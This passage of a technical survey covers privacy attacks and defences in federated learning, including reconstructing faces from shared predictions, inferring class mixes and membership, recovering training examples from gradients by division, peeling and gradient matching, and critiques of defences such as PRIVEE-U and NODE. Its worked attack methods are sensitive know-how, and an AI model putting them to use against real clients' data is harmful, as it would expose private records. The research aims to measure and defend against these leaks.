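| PRIVEE-U+ | 2.50 | 0 |

Rounding again made almost no difference, and adding enough noise to stop the attack ruined the predictions. PRIVEE-U appears to solve the problem. A trusted coordinator multiplies each probability by a random factor before releasing it, using larger factors for larger probabilities. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted class never changes.

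But an MSE of 20.5 doesn't show that the defence gives 200 times as much privacy. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, even the worst guess within that range has an MSE of at most 1. If Madabushi and colleagues standardized them to a variance of 1, always guessing the mean gives an MSE of 1. Either way, the attacker did far worse than it could have by ignoring the predictions, so the defence misled this particular attacker. The paper's scale is also inconsistent. Without any defence, the same attack on the same dataset has an MSE of 0.103 in one test and between 3.8 and 5.4 in another. *OPUS-VFL* (2025), which describes another defence, has the same problem, reporting an MSE of 6.85 with two clients and 79.64 with six, compared with generally less than 8 for competing schemes.

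An attacker who knows how PRIVEE-U works could partly undo it. The released value for class $j$ is

$$p_j = c_j(1 + \sigma u_j) - \frac{2}{K}$$

where $c_j$ is the true probability, $K$ is the number of classes and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the distortion. To choose the random number $u_j$, the coordinator divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal slices and uses a higher slice for a higher-ranked class. The attacker can see the ranking, so they know which slice each $u_j$ came from.

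Suppose the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, $\sigma$ is 1, and the random numbers are 0.4 and 0.9. The coordinator releases −0.72 and 0.52. The attacker adds $2/K = 1$ to each and gets 0.28 and 1.52. The factor for the smaller probability must be between 1 and 1.5, so the probability itself is between 0.187 and 0.28. The factor for the larger probability is between 1.5 and 2, so the probability is at least 0.76. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the smaller one must be between 0.187 and 0.24.

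With ten classes and $\sigma$ at about 4.8, a setting used in several of the tests, the factor for the top class lies between 5.3 and 5.8. An attacker can then estimate the top probability to within about 9% from a single release. The generative attack works with rounded probabilities, so it might well work with these estimates too, but Madabushi and colleagues apparently ran it on the distorted values as released.

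Madabushi and colleagues analyse an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. The coordinator draws new random numbers each time, and the attacker uses the smallest value released for each class. The expected error in the recovered probabilities shrinks in proportion to $1/(T+1)$ after $T$ queries, so after 99 queries it is a fiftieth of what it was after one. They recommend limiting repeated queries and acknowledge that PRIVEE does not provide differential privacy.

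### Sharing predictions about public data

In federated distillation, clients also share predictions instead of parameters or gradients, but the predictions are about different data. In FedMD, a well-known version, every client has a private dataset and a copy of the same public one. Each client trains its own model, uses it to classify the public examples, and sends the server the logits, which are the scores for each class before softmax. The server averages the logits and sends the result back, and the clients train their models to match it. The clients can use different kinds of model.

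In *Breaching FedMD*, Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) tested whether a server that follows this protocol could reconstruct private photographs. The task was face recognition, with each person as a class. The server has access to the public photographs and every client's logits for them, but to nothing computed directly from a private photograph.

The public dataset has two parts. One contains ordinary photographs of people who aren't targets. The other shows everyone, including the targets, either wearing a mask, at a younger age or blurred, depending on the dataset. The clients' private data are clear, unmasked adult photographs of the targets.

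### From class scores to a face

Public photographs can reveal something about a private face because a classifier's scores reflect resemblance. If a client's model gives a stranger's photograph a slightly raised score for Anna, whose photographs are private, the stranger probably looks a little like her. The server can collect such scores for public photographs of thousands of strangers.

The paired-logits inversion attack starts by training a model of the server's own on the public data. The server then has two sets of scores for each public photograph, one from a client's model and one from its own. It converts both to probabilities and trains an inversion network to turn each pair back into the photograph:

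$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left\lVert G_\theta(p_i^{\text{server}}, p_i^{\text{client}}) - x_i \right\rVert$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the inversion network and $x_i$ is the public photograph. Training uses only ordinary photographs of people who aren't targets.

To reconstruct Anna's face, the server needs the pair of predictions that her private photographs would produce. It can't observe them, but it can estimate them. The client's model should be confident because it was trained on clear photographs of Anna, while the server's model should be unsure because it was trained only on photographs of her in a mask. If both models were confident, the picture would probably be a masked one, which the server already has. The gap in confidence therefore guides the reconstruction towards her unmasked face.

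Takahashi and colleagues set the client's probability for Anna to 1. For the server's model, they maximize

$$p_{\text{Anna}} + \alpha H(p)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The solution makes Anna $e^{1/\alpha}$ times as likely as anyone else. With 1,000 people and $\alpha = 5$, the value in the experiments, her probability is 0.122% and everyone else's is 0.100%. The server feeds this invented pair into the inversion network, which outputs a face.

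The server can also steer the network towards a starting image. To make this image, it uses image-generating networks to remove the mask, age the face or reduce the blur in the public pictures of Anna, then averages the results. With ten clients, it gets ten candidate faces and chooses one that is unlike the others and not too noisy. The most distinctive face tended to come from the client that held the target's private photographs, which is evidence that those photographs affected the result.

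The attack recovers a typical member of a class, not a particular training example. When each class is one person, the result is a likeness of that person. If the classes were diseases, the result might be an average-looking scan that didn't identify any patient.

### Scoring the faces

Takahashi and colleagues average each person's private photographs and, separately, their public ones. They count an attack as successful if the reconstructed face is closer to the target's private average than to anyone else's private average or to any public average, including the target's own. Returning the target's masked public picture therefore doesn't count. They measure closeness with SSIM, an image similarity score that is 1 for identical images.

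The table shows the results for FedMD with ten clients and 200 targets. The last two columns give the similarity to the private photographs.

| Dataset | Public pictures of the targets | Success rate | Reconstructed faces | Starting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | masked | 79.0% | 0.476 | 0.923 |
| LAG | younger | 63.5% | 0.357 | 0.483 |
| FaceScrub | blurred | 74.5% | 0.560 | 0.860 |

An older attack that uses only the clients' predictions succeeded for 10%, 0% and 7% of the targets on the three datasets. In a separate test, adding the server's predictions to the new attack raised its success rate by 5 to 14.5 percentage points. Takahashi and colleagues also ran an attack on gradients for comparison, which succeeded for 85.5% to 98.5% of the targets and did better than the new attack on all three datasets.

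But on every dataset, the starting images, which the server had before using any client's predictions, were more similar to the private photographs than the reconstructions were. For LFW, it isn't clear how much the predictions added. When the server gave the starting image much more weight, the success rate rose to 100%, which suggests that the masked pictures were almost enough to identify people.

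LAG provides better evidence of a leak. Giving the starting image the same extra weight cut the success rate to 2%, while ignoring it gave 65.5%. The predictions evidently supplied information that the younger pictures lacked.

Similarity can also fall while the attack's success rate rises. A temperature setting controls how much information about the lower-ranked classes reaches the inversion network. On LAG, raising the temperature from its lowest to its highest value reduced similarity from 0.543 to 0.290 but increased the success rate from 2.5% to 66%. At high temperatures, the reconstructed faces look like noisy composites of several people, but they keep features that distinguish the target. A privacy test based only on image error would have ranked the less successful attack as more dangerous.

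### Newer attacks on federated distillation

More recent attacks extract other information from the same predictions. In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) infer how common each class is in a client's private data. A hospital's mix of diagnoses, for example, may be confidential even if no patient can be identified.

Their method relies on the client's model being biased toward classes that are common in its training data. In one test, they trained a model on data with many cats and trucks. When it classified pictures of horses, it gave cats an average probability of 22% and trucks 7%, more than any other wrong answer. To estimate the client's class proportions, the server picks public images that cover all the classes evenly and averages the client's probabilities over them.

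On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this estimate was off by about 3 percentage points per class when clients' data were moderately uneven. Shi and colleagues compare it with randomly generated proportions, which were off by 8. As with the bank data, a constant guess is a better baseline. Guessing 10% for every class would be off by about 7 points if each client's proportions came from the distribution the paper describes, so the attack still halves the error.

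Shi and colleagues also test membership inference, which asks whether a client trained on a particular example. The server adds the example to the public dataset and checks whether the client's model is unusually confident about it. In the most successful test, the attack identified 36% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The attack recovers no data, because the server must already have the example, but it can still be harmful if, for example, the training set is a list of patients with one disease.

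Noise during training reduced both leaks, at a high cost. The clients in this test clipped their gradients and added noise to them.

| Noise level | $\varepsilon$ | Model accuracy | Training examples identified (1% false alarms) | Error in class proportions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 59.1% | 15.8% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% | 0.09 |
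| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, membership inference was barely better than chance, but the model had lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy. An $\varepsilon$ of 231 still offers no meaningful privacy guarantee. Class proportions also continued to leak, as the inferred proportions were more accurate than randomly generated ones, which had an error of 0.42 on similarly distributed data.

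In *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the server copies the client's model by training its own model to reproduce the client's logits on the public data. It combines logits from several rounds and gives later ones more weight, so rounds 8, 9 and 10 would get weights of 8/27, 9/27 and 10/27. The copy can enable attacks that require access to a model, though it is not itself private data.

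The attack works even when the public data are unrelated to the private data. In one setting, the public images were CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles and the private ones were house numbers. Wan and colleagues also prove that if a share $\alpha$ of the public examples comes from the same distribution as the private data, the difference between the copy's errors on public and private data is at most proportional to $1 - \alpha$. Public data that resemble the private data make training more effective, but they also make the copy more accurate on data like the client's.

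Their defence, FedLP, adds noise to the score of a single class. The client tries each class and picks the one where the noise would most disturb a server that is training a copy. They prove that, for small amounts of noise, this disturbs the copying at least as much, on average, as spreading the same amount over all the classes. They also report a better balance between accuracy and protection than earlier defences achieved.

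However, the noise in each round is a single random number, which the client adds to the chosen class's score for every public image. A server that knows this could compare the client's average score for each class with the previous round's and subtract any sudden jump. The copying attack that Wan and colleagues used to test FedLP averages scores over rounds but does not check for such jumps, so their test could overstate the protection.

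## Recovering training examples from shared gradients

A gradient can reveal more about the training data than a prediction does. In one common type of layer, the gradient contains the training example multiplied by a number that the client also sends. A server that receives the gradient of a single example can therefore recover that example by division. The gradient of a batch mixes the examples together, and much of the research since 2019 has been about separating them. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that exactly recovered 94.7% of the photographs in batches of 128, using one gradient and without tampering with the training. The same attack recovered only 1.7% of handwritten digits.

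### Exact recovery from a linear layer

In a linear layer, also called a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a bias $b$, so its output is $z = w \cdot x + b$. Let $\delta = \partial \ell / \partial z$ be the error signal, meaning how fast the loss changes with that output. (It is unrelated to reconstruction error.) The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta$$

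The client sends both. Unless $\delta$ is zero, the server can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient and get $x$.

If the input is $(2, -1, 3)$ and the error signal is 0.5, the weight gradient is $(1, -0.5, 1.5)$ and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input exactly. The arithmetic is the same whether the input is a photograph, a medical record or a reinforcement-learning agent's observation.

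Now add a second example, $(0, 4, 1)$, with an error signal of 0.25. Its weight gradient is $(0, 1, 0.25)$. The client sends only the totals, $(1, 0.5, 1.75)$ and 0.75, and the division gives

$$\frac{(1,\ 0.5,\ 1.75)}{0.75} \approx (1.33,\ 0.67,\ 2.33)$$

The reconstruction is two-thirds of the first example plus one-third of the second, so it matches neither, though nothing about it looks wrong. Averaging over the batch instead of summing gives the same result, because it divides both gradients by the same number.

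The mixture can also fall well outside the range of the real data, because the shares always add up to 1 but some can be negative. For example, if the second error signal were −0.25, the result would be $(4, -6, 5)$, which is twice the first example minus the second.

Some neurons' gradients combine only part of the batch. Many networks pass the layer's output through a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. An example that gives a neuron a negative output therefore contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch gives the neuron a positive output, the division recovers that example exactly.

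Image classifiers usually start with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In these networks, the division recovers only the input to the first linear layer, which is a processed version of the image. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a passive server can work back from that input to the original image. The recovered values show which ReLUs were active, so the server can calculate the error signals one layer further back. Those signals and the layer's weight gradient give equations for the layer's input. The server solves them and repeats the process until it reaches the image. For some layers, the attack needs fewer than 5% of the equations that earlier work considered necessary.

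### Gradient matching

Gradient matching can in principle be used on any network whose gradients the server can compute. The server makes up a dummy example $x'$ and label $y'$, computes their gradient on its own copy of the model, and compares it with the client's gradient $g$. It then adjusts the dummy data to bring the two closer, often over thousands of steps:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x', y') - g \right\rVert^2$$

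For example, a model might have a single weight, currently 1, and predict $y$ as the weight times $x$. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to the weight is then $2(x - y)x$. If the client's example is $x = 3$ with label $y = 1$, the client shares a gradient of 12. A server that knows the label might start with the guess $x' = 2$, which gives a gradient of 4. Because 4 is too low, the server raises $x'$ until the gradients match, at $x' = 3$.

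But $x' = -2$ also gives 12. If $x$ is the brightness of a pixel, the server can rule out the negative value. If it doesn't know the label, infinitely many pairs match, such as $x' = 2$ with $y' = -1$. Real networks have far more parameters, which provide more equations, but different inputs can still produce the same gradient, so attackers add assumptions about what the data look like.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). According to Eltaras and colleagues, it recovered accurate pixels for batches of up to eight small images, mainly from simple networks with smooth activation functions. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients and penalized large differences between neighbouring pixels. This extended recovery to batches of up to 100 low-resolution images.

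Some of this success came from information that a server wouldn't normally have. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang et al., 2021) examined the hidden assumptions behind four attacks. One assumed that the server knew the private labels. Two others inferred the labels with a method that works when every image in the batch has a different label.

The label of a single example is easy to infer. At the output, the error signal for each class is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the signals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the negative one identifies the label. In a batch, the signals from different examples add up and can cancel.

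The other assumption was that the attacker knows the exact means and variances that batch normalization layers use to rescale each feature of the private batch. The published code for *Inverting Gradients* gave the attacker these statistics, which clients have no need to share. According to *CENSOR* (2025), attacks perform much worse without such assumptions and work only on low-resolution images.

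But a server may be able to estimate these statistics, because clients often send running averages of them along with the model. Suppose a running mean combines 90% of its old value with 10% of the new batch's mean, and one training step by a client moves it from 5.0 to 5.2. The batch's mean must then have been 7.0. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) describes an attack that estimates batch statistics and uses them to recover images from clients at high risk.

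Large batches remained the main obstacle to recovering examples. *ARES* (2026) explains that the contributions of different examples become harder to separate as the batch grows, so gradient matching tends to work well only on small batches of simple images. Some people are still exposed, because a client may hold only one or a few examples.

### Peeling a batch apart

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 handle larger batches in several ways, but they rely on different assumptions about the server and the model. With one local step, the client sends the gradient of a single batch.

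| Attack | Server | Network | Examples per update | Local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeling | passive | two fully connected layers, 1,000 hidden neurons | 64 to 1,024 | 1 |
| Peeling with altered biases | malicious; one version also needs a batch of similar data | same | 64 to 1,024 | 1 |
| Verifiable inversion | malicious; knows the range of each feature | three fully connected layers | 2,048 (main test) | 1 |
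| Subspace constraints | passive | three fully connected layers, or VGG-16 | 16 to 256 | 1 |
| Denoising, photographs | passive, with surrogate images | VGG-16 | 4 to 256 | 1 |
| Denoising, faces | passive, with surrogate images | ResNet-18 | 16 | 5 passes over the data |

VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are standard convolutional image classifiers.

The peeling attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi starts with a neuron that responds to only one example. Suppose neuron A responds only to $(2, -1, 3)$, while neuron B responds to both examples, with the error signals of 0.5 and 0.25 used above. Division at neuron A gives $(2, -1, 3)$. The server runs this example through its own copy of the model and finds that its error signal at neuron B is 0.5. It subtracts the example's contribution from neuron B's gradients:

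$$(1,\ 0.5,\ 1.75) - (1,\ -0.5,\ 1.5) = (0,\ 1,\ 0.25), \qquad 0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$$

Dividing again gives $(0, 4, 1)$. In a larger batch, each subtraction can leave other neurons with only one unknown example, and the process repeats.

To calculate the error signal, the server also needs the example's label. It tries every possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the bias gradient at neuron A. If the candidate is a mixture rather than a real training example, no label reproduces that gradient. The server then discards the candidate, because subtracting it would corrupt everything recovered afterwards.

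The idea comes from Luby transform codes, which protect files against lost packets. Each packet combines several pieces of the file. The receiver finds a packet containing just one piece, removes that piece from the other packets, and looks for packets that now contain only one unknown piece.

Peeling can recover examples missed by earlier attacks that only searched for isolated ones. A neuron responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. If three examples lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a boundary can separate 1 or 3 from the other two, but not 2. Once the server has subtracted 1 or 3, it can isolate 2.

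The table shows the average share of each batch that a passive server recovered.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
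| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The headline recovery rate of 94% to 100% for batches of up to 128 is accurate for ImageNet but not for most of the other datasets. Recovery also falls sharply for batches larger than 128. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar pictures, so the gap between them at 128 may be mostly chance. If a cascade stalls early, the server fails to recover most of the batch.

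The cascade can start only because neurons respond unevenly. If every neuron responded to each of 100 examples with a probability of one half, the chance that a given neuron responded to exactly one of them would be about $10^{-28}$. In practice, some neurons rarely respond, and when they do, it is to unusual examples. In one batch of 256 photographs, the attack recovered 61 over five passes and then stalled. The first photographs it recovered were unusually dark or otherwise atypical. In medical data, the first record recovered might be that of the patient with the rarest condition.

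A malicious server can set the biases so that the cascade lasts longer. In the ideal pattern for Luby codes, half the neurons respond to two examples, a sixth to three, and so on, with just enough isolated examples to start the cascade. One version of the attack, which needs no data of its own, recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300. Another, which uses a batch of similar data to set the biases, recovered HARUS batches of 512 in full.

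All of these tests used a network whose first layer is fully connected, which is common for tabular data but not for images. The passive tests used freshly initialized weights, so their results are evidence only about the start of training. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave to future work the case where clients take several local steps.

### Recovery with a certificate

The malicious server in *No More Guessing* isolates records by dividing the data into slices with parallel boundaries. It creates these boundaries by giving every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Subtracting the rescaled gradients of two neighbouring neurons removes every record that activates both, leaving a weighted sum of the records between their boundaries. If the result is zero, the slice is empty. In the next round, the server divides the non-empty slices more finely.

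The server must then work out whether a slice contains one record or several. To do this, it changes the last layer's weights between rounds, which changes each record's error signal. Suppose a slice contains $(2, -1, 3)$ and $(0, 4, 1)$, with error signals of 0.5 and 0.25 in one round and 0.2 and 0.4 in the next. The weighted sum in the first round is $(1, 0.5, 1.75)$. If the new boundaries fail to separate the records, the next sum is $(0.4, 1.4, 1)$, which is not a multiple of the first, so the slice must still hold more than one record.

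If the boundaries do separate the records, the server gets $(0.4, -0.2, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1.6, 0.4)$. The old sum is exactly 2.5 times the first plus 0.625 times the second. If the records are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and such a combination exists, then with probability 1 each non-empty slice contains a single record. The server can then divide by the bias gradient as before.

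On a client with 2,048 census records, the attack recovered all of them within 11 rounds and certified them in round 12. An older slicing attack needed 20 rounds, even when given the smallest gap between records. After four rounds, the older attack had correctly recovered nearly 1,000 records, more than the new one, but it had also produced about 430 false ones and had no way to distinguish them from the correct ones. False records may also be hard for a person to spot, because a garbled census record can look plausible in a way that a garbled photograph often doesn't.

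Local training weakens the certificate because the model changes while the client is processing its data. In a test with 1,024 records and 30 attack rounds, the server ended up with about 804 correct records and 182 false ones when clients took two local steps per round. With 40 local steps, it had about 259 correct and 27 false. The clients used a low learning rate of 0.0001, so their models changed little, and a higher rate would probably have made the attack harder.

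The attack also needs the same client to take part with the same data for many rounds. A client that inspected the model would notice that all the first-layer neurons had identical weights.

### Narrowing the search and cleaning up the result

When exact recovery fails, linear layers can still make gradient matching easier. In the two-example batch, the mixtures $(1.33, 0.67, 2.33)$ and $(4, -6, 5)$ both lie on the straight line through the two private examples. A server that obtains these mixtures from two neurons can calculate the line and search only along it. With three examples the mixtures lie on a plane, and with 16 they lie in a 15-dimensional space. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so with a batch of 16 such images the server can search for each one in 15 dimensions instead of 3,072.

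Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, added this restriction to gradient matching at each fully connected layer. They measured image quality with LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal features, where 0 means identical. On batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images, one version of their method scored 0.206, compared with 0.482 for *Inverting Gradients* and 0.286 for the Cocktail Party Attack, which separates mixed gradients. On batches of 256, all three scored between 0.57 and 0.60.

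The benefit depends on the activation function. On batches of 128 images from Tiny-ImageNet, the same version scored 0.092 when the network used a leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through. With an ordinary ReLU it scored 0.664, much worse than the Cocktail Party Attack's 0.275. At most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to determine the space.

Knowing the true labels can still help an attack, too. With VGG-16, Bouros and Liavas tried to recover the processed images that enter the first fully connected layer. For batches of 128, giving one version of the attack the true labels raised the similarity from 0.676 to 0.982, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Huang and colleagues warned about this kind of help in 2021.

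Carletti and colleagues improve an attack's reconstructions by denoising them afterward. The server first attacks its own surrogate images to get pairs of noisy reconstructions and originals. It trains a denoising model on about 85,000 of these pairs, then applies the model to the victim's reconstructed images. The model learns the flaws specific to that attack rather than noise in general.

For photographs in batches of 256, denoising the images recovered by the Cocktail Party Attack raised their average PSNR from 12.35 to 14.78 decibels. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a drop in RMSE from roughly 0.24 to 0.18. If pixel values were spread evenly from black to white, guessing the mean for every pixel would give an RMSE of 0.29, and denoising would raise the variance explained from about 30% to 60%. Most photographs vary less than that, so the true percentages are probably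 lower.

Other measures gave conflicting results on the improvement. DreamSim, a distance designed to match human perception, improved from 0.60 to 0.44, but LPIPS worsened from 0.48 to 0.54. Carletti and colleagues prefer DreamSim because the denoised pictures look closer to the originals, though how people judge such images is a separate question. Some of the added detail may come from the surrogate images rather than the gradient. A denoiser trained on dogs can add plausible fur to a blurry dog without any information about the real dog's fur.

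The face test is closer to ordinary federated learning, because the clients made five passes over their data before sending their updates. Denoising cut the DreamSim distance from 0.56 to 0.30. When the victims' photographs came from a different collection than the surrogate images, the distance still fell from 0.54 to 0.37.

### Scoring a whole batch

A batch gradient is a sum, so it does not depend on the order of the examples. The experimenter therefore has to match each reconstruction to an original before calculating an average error. Suppose the private values are 2 and 8 and the attacker's estimates are 8 and 3. The RMSE is 5.5 if the values are compared in that order, which is worse than the blind-guess error of 3. It is 0.7 if they are paired the other way.

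The better pairing is fairer to the attack, but it can also reward guessing. If 100 private values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and an attacker draws 100 random numbers from the same range, the RMSE after the best possible pairing is typically about 0.06, compared with 0.29 for always guessing the mean. Variance explained would be about 96%, even though the attacker had seen no gradient. The baseline's guesses therefore have to be paired with the originals in the same way as the attack's reconstructions. The effect is much smaller with photographs, because a random picture is hardly ever close to a particular original.

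Scoring only the best reconstructions lowers the error further. When Bouros and Liavas let an attack produce 32 images for a batch of 16, its LPIPS score improved from 0.161 to 0.034. Part of the improvement is real because the attack often produces duplicates, and the extra images give it more chances to recover every original. But the score covers only the best 16 images, and an attacker would have to recognize and discard the other 16, which is usually possible with photographs and much harder with tabular data.

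Average reconstruction error doesn't show how many records an attack recovered exactly. Suppose one attack recovers 61 of 256 records perfectly and learns nothing about the others, so it guesses the mean for them. If all the records vary equally, the attack explains about 24% of the variance. An attack that produces a vague estimate of every record could also explain 24%, even though it may not fully expose anyone's data.

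A count of recovered examples separates the two cases. The count requires a strict definition of success, and *No More Guessing* treats a record as correct only if its distance from the original is below $10^{-9}$. The number of false records should be reported with it. A certificate lets the attacker tell correct records from false ones without the originals, so the count reflects what the attacker knows and not just what an experimenter can confirm afterwards.

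### Defences

In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) tested several defences against five attacks. They used ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which make inversion easier. The table gives SSIM scores on CIFAR-10 for an early gradient-matching attack and for CI-Net, a newer attack based on a generative model. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is identical to the original image.

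| Defence | Model accuracy | Early attack | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.375 | 0.987 |
| Removing 90% of the gradient's entries | 89.7% | 0.032 | 0.851 |
| Soteria (masks part of the last layer's gradient) | 89.2% | 0.114 | 0.412 |
| Random noise, scale 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.096 | 0.944 |
| Random noise, scale 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.128 | 0.293 |
| Gradient dropout | 87.8% | 0.067 | 0.165 |
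| NODE, cosine similarity 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.026 | 0.242 |

Removing most of the gradient seems to defend very well against the early attack but poorly against CI-Net. Carletti and colleagues got a similar result with faces. Once the attacker had trained a denoiser on compressed updates, a compression method set to a sparsity of 0.95 left the DreamSim distance at 0.30, the same as with no defence. Rounding the gradients to three bits worked better, raising the distance to 0.53.

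Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, isn't a reliable defense either. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) cites evidence that an attacker can use small-batch updates to infer which neurons were off.

Enough noise stops these attacks, but the amount needed depends on the network. Bouros and Liavas clipped the gradients of batches of 32 and added Gaussian noise. With three fully connected layers, some images stayed recognizable until the noise was about as large as the gradient. With VGG-16, some were still recognizable when the noise was about 5.6 times as large as the gradient. Noise also made the denoising model of Carletti and colleagues ineffective, because the model can't restore details when the underlying attack recovers almost nothing. Formal bounds for noisy gradients are useful because none of these results shows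 what a better attack could do.

Ren and Zhang's own defence, NODE, adds noise exactly perpendicular to the gradient and fixes the cosine of the angle between the original and released gradients. At a cosine of 0.2, the value in the table, the noise is 4.9 times as large as the gradient. Bouros and Liavas still recovered some images from VGG-16 at a slightly higher ratio of noise to gradient. The networks differ, so NODE may protect better than this comparison suggests, but none of the five attacks used to test it had subspace constraints.

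Ren and Zhang also state that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as ordinary noise, as long as no example's gradient is too much larger than the average. This appears to be wrong, because the fixed angle lets the server test exactly whether a suspected example could have produced the gradient it received. Suppose a client with a single example has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and NODE adds $(0, 4.9)$. The server receives $(1, 4.9)$, which has a length of about 5, so it can infer that the true gradient has a length of 1 and is perpendicular to the added noise. A server that suspects a particular photograph can compute its gradient, subtract that from the received gradient to get the implied noise, and check both conditions. The true photograph always passes, while almost any other fails. Under differential privacy, the released gradient would have to be nearly as likely with a different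 photograph. The two conditions are far too few to rebuild an image from scratch, but they are enough to confirm that the client used a suspected photograph.

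## Recovering experience from gradients in federated reinforcement learning

In federated reinforcement learning, each of a client's training examples is an experience, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A gradient can determine the state and action exactly, but it combines the reward and next state into a single number, which many different pairs can produce. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) uses a model of the environment to choose among these pairs. From gradients of single experiences, its attack recovered most of the actions and reconstructed the states almost exactly. In one game, though, its reward estimates may have been worse than blind guesses.

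### One number for two unknowns

Each client trains a network $Q_\theta$ to estimate q values. For an experience $(s, a, r, s')$, the temporal-difference loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - y\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s',a')$$

where $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the parameters. Training treats the target $y$ as fixed, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \big(Q_\theta(s,a) - y\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

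The bracket is the temporal-difference error. The reward and the next state affect the gradient only through $y$.

Suppose a robot on a track moves right from position 2 to position 3 and earns a reward of 1. The network's q value for the move is 8, the best q value at position 3 is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so the error is $8 - 10 = -2$. Suppose an attacker instead guesses a reward of 2.8 and a next position of 7, where the best q value is 8. The target is again $2.8 + 0.9 \times 8 = 10$, and the error is again −2. Both experiences also start with the same state and action, so their gradients are identical and gradient matching cannot distinguish them. If the clients also shared their rewards, an attacker could subtract the reward from the target and learn the next state's value.

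The state and action are easier to recover. If they enter a fully connected layer together, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient gives both exactly. Other networks take only the state and return a Q-value for each action. The loss then involves only the chosen action's output, so the last layer's bias gradient has a single nonzero entry, whose position identifies the action.

In *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, Li, Ding and Zhao (2023) applied this rule to simulated robots that move around a room to get a better view of an object, and identified the action correctly in all 240 samples. They also recovered the target $y$ with an average error of about 1%, but warned that the reward itself may not be recoverable because the gradient calculation doesn't use it directly. He and Anle describe their work as the first on data reconstruction in federated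 reinforcement learning, although Li and colleagues had studied the same threat two years earlier.

### Ruling out impossible experiences

An environment's dynamics are the rules by which an action leads from one state to the next. The attacker in He and Anle's scenario has some sample experiences and uses them to train a model $f$ that predicts the next state from a state and an action. The attack then works as follows:

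1. The attacker intercepts one client's gradient before the server combines it with others.
2. They draw random values for the state, action, reward and next state.
3. They compute the gradient that these values would produce on an identical network, and its squared distance from the client's gradient.
4. They add three penalties for implausible values.
5. They adjust all four values to reduce the total, and repeat steps 3 to 5.

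With tildes marking the attacker's estimates, the penalties are

$$\alpha\lVert \tilde{s} - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \beta\,d(\tilde{r})^2 + \kappa\lVert f(\tilde{s},\tilde{a}) - \tilde{s}' \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the average state in the attacker's sample, $d(\tilde{r})$ is how far the reward lies outside its known range, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are weights.

On the track, the model predicts that moving right from 2 leads to 3. The true experience therefore has no dynamics penalty, while the false one has a penalty of $(3-7)^2 = 16$. If rewards range from 0 to 2, the false reward of 2.8 exceeds the range by 0.8, which adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Once the attacker knows that the next position is 3, they can calculate the reward as $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$.

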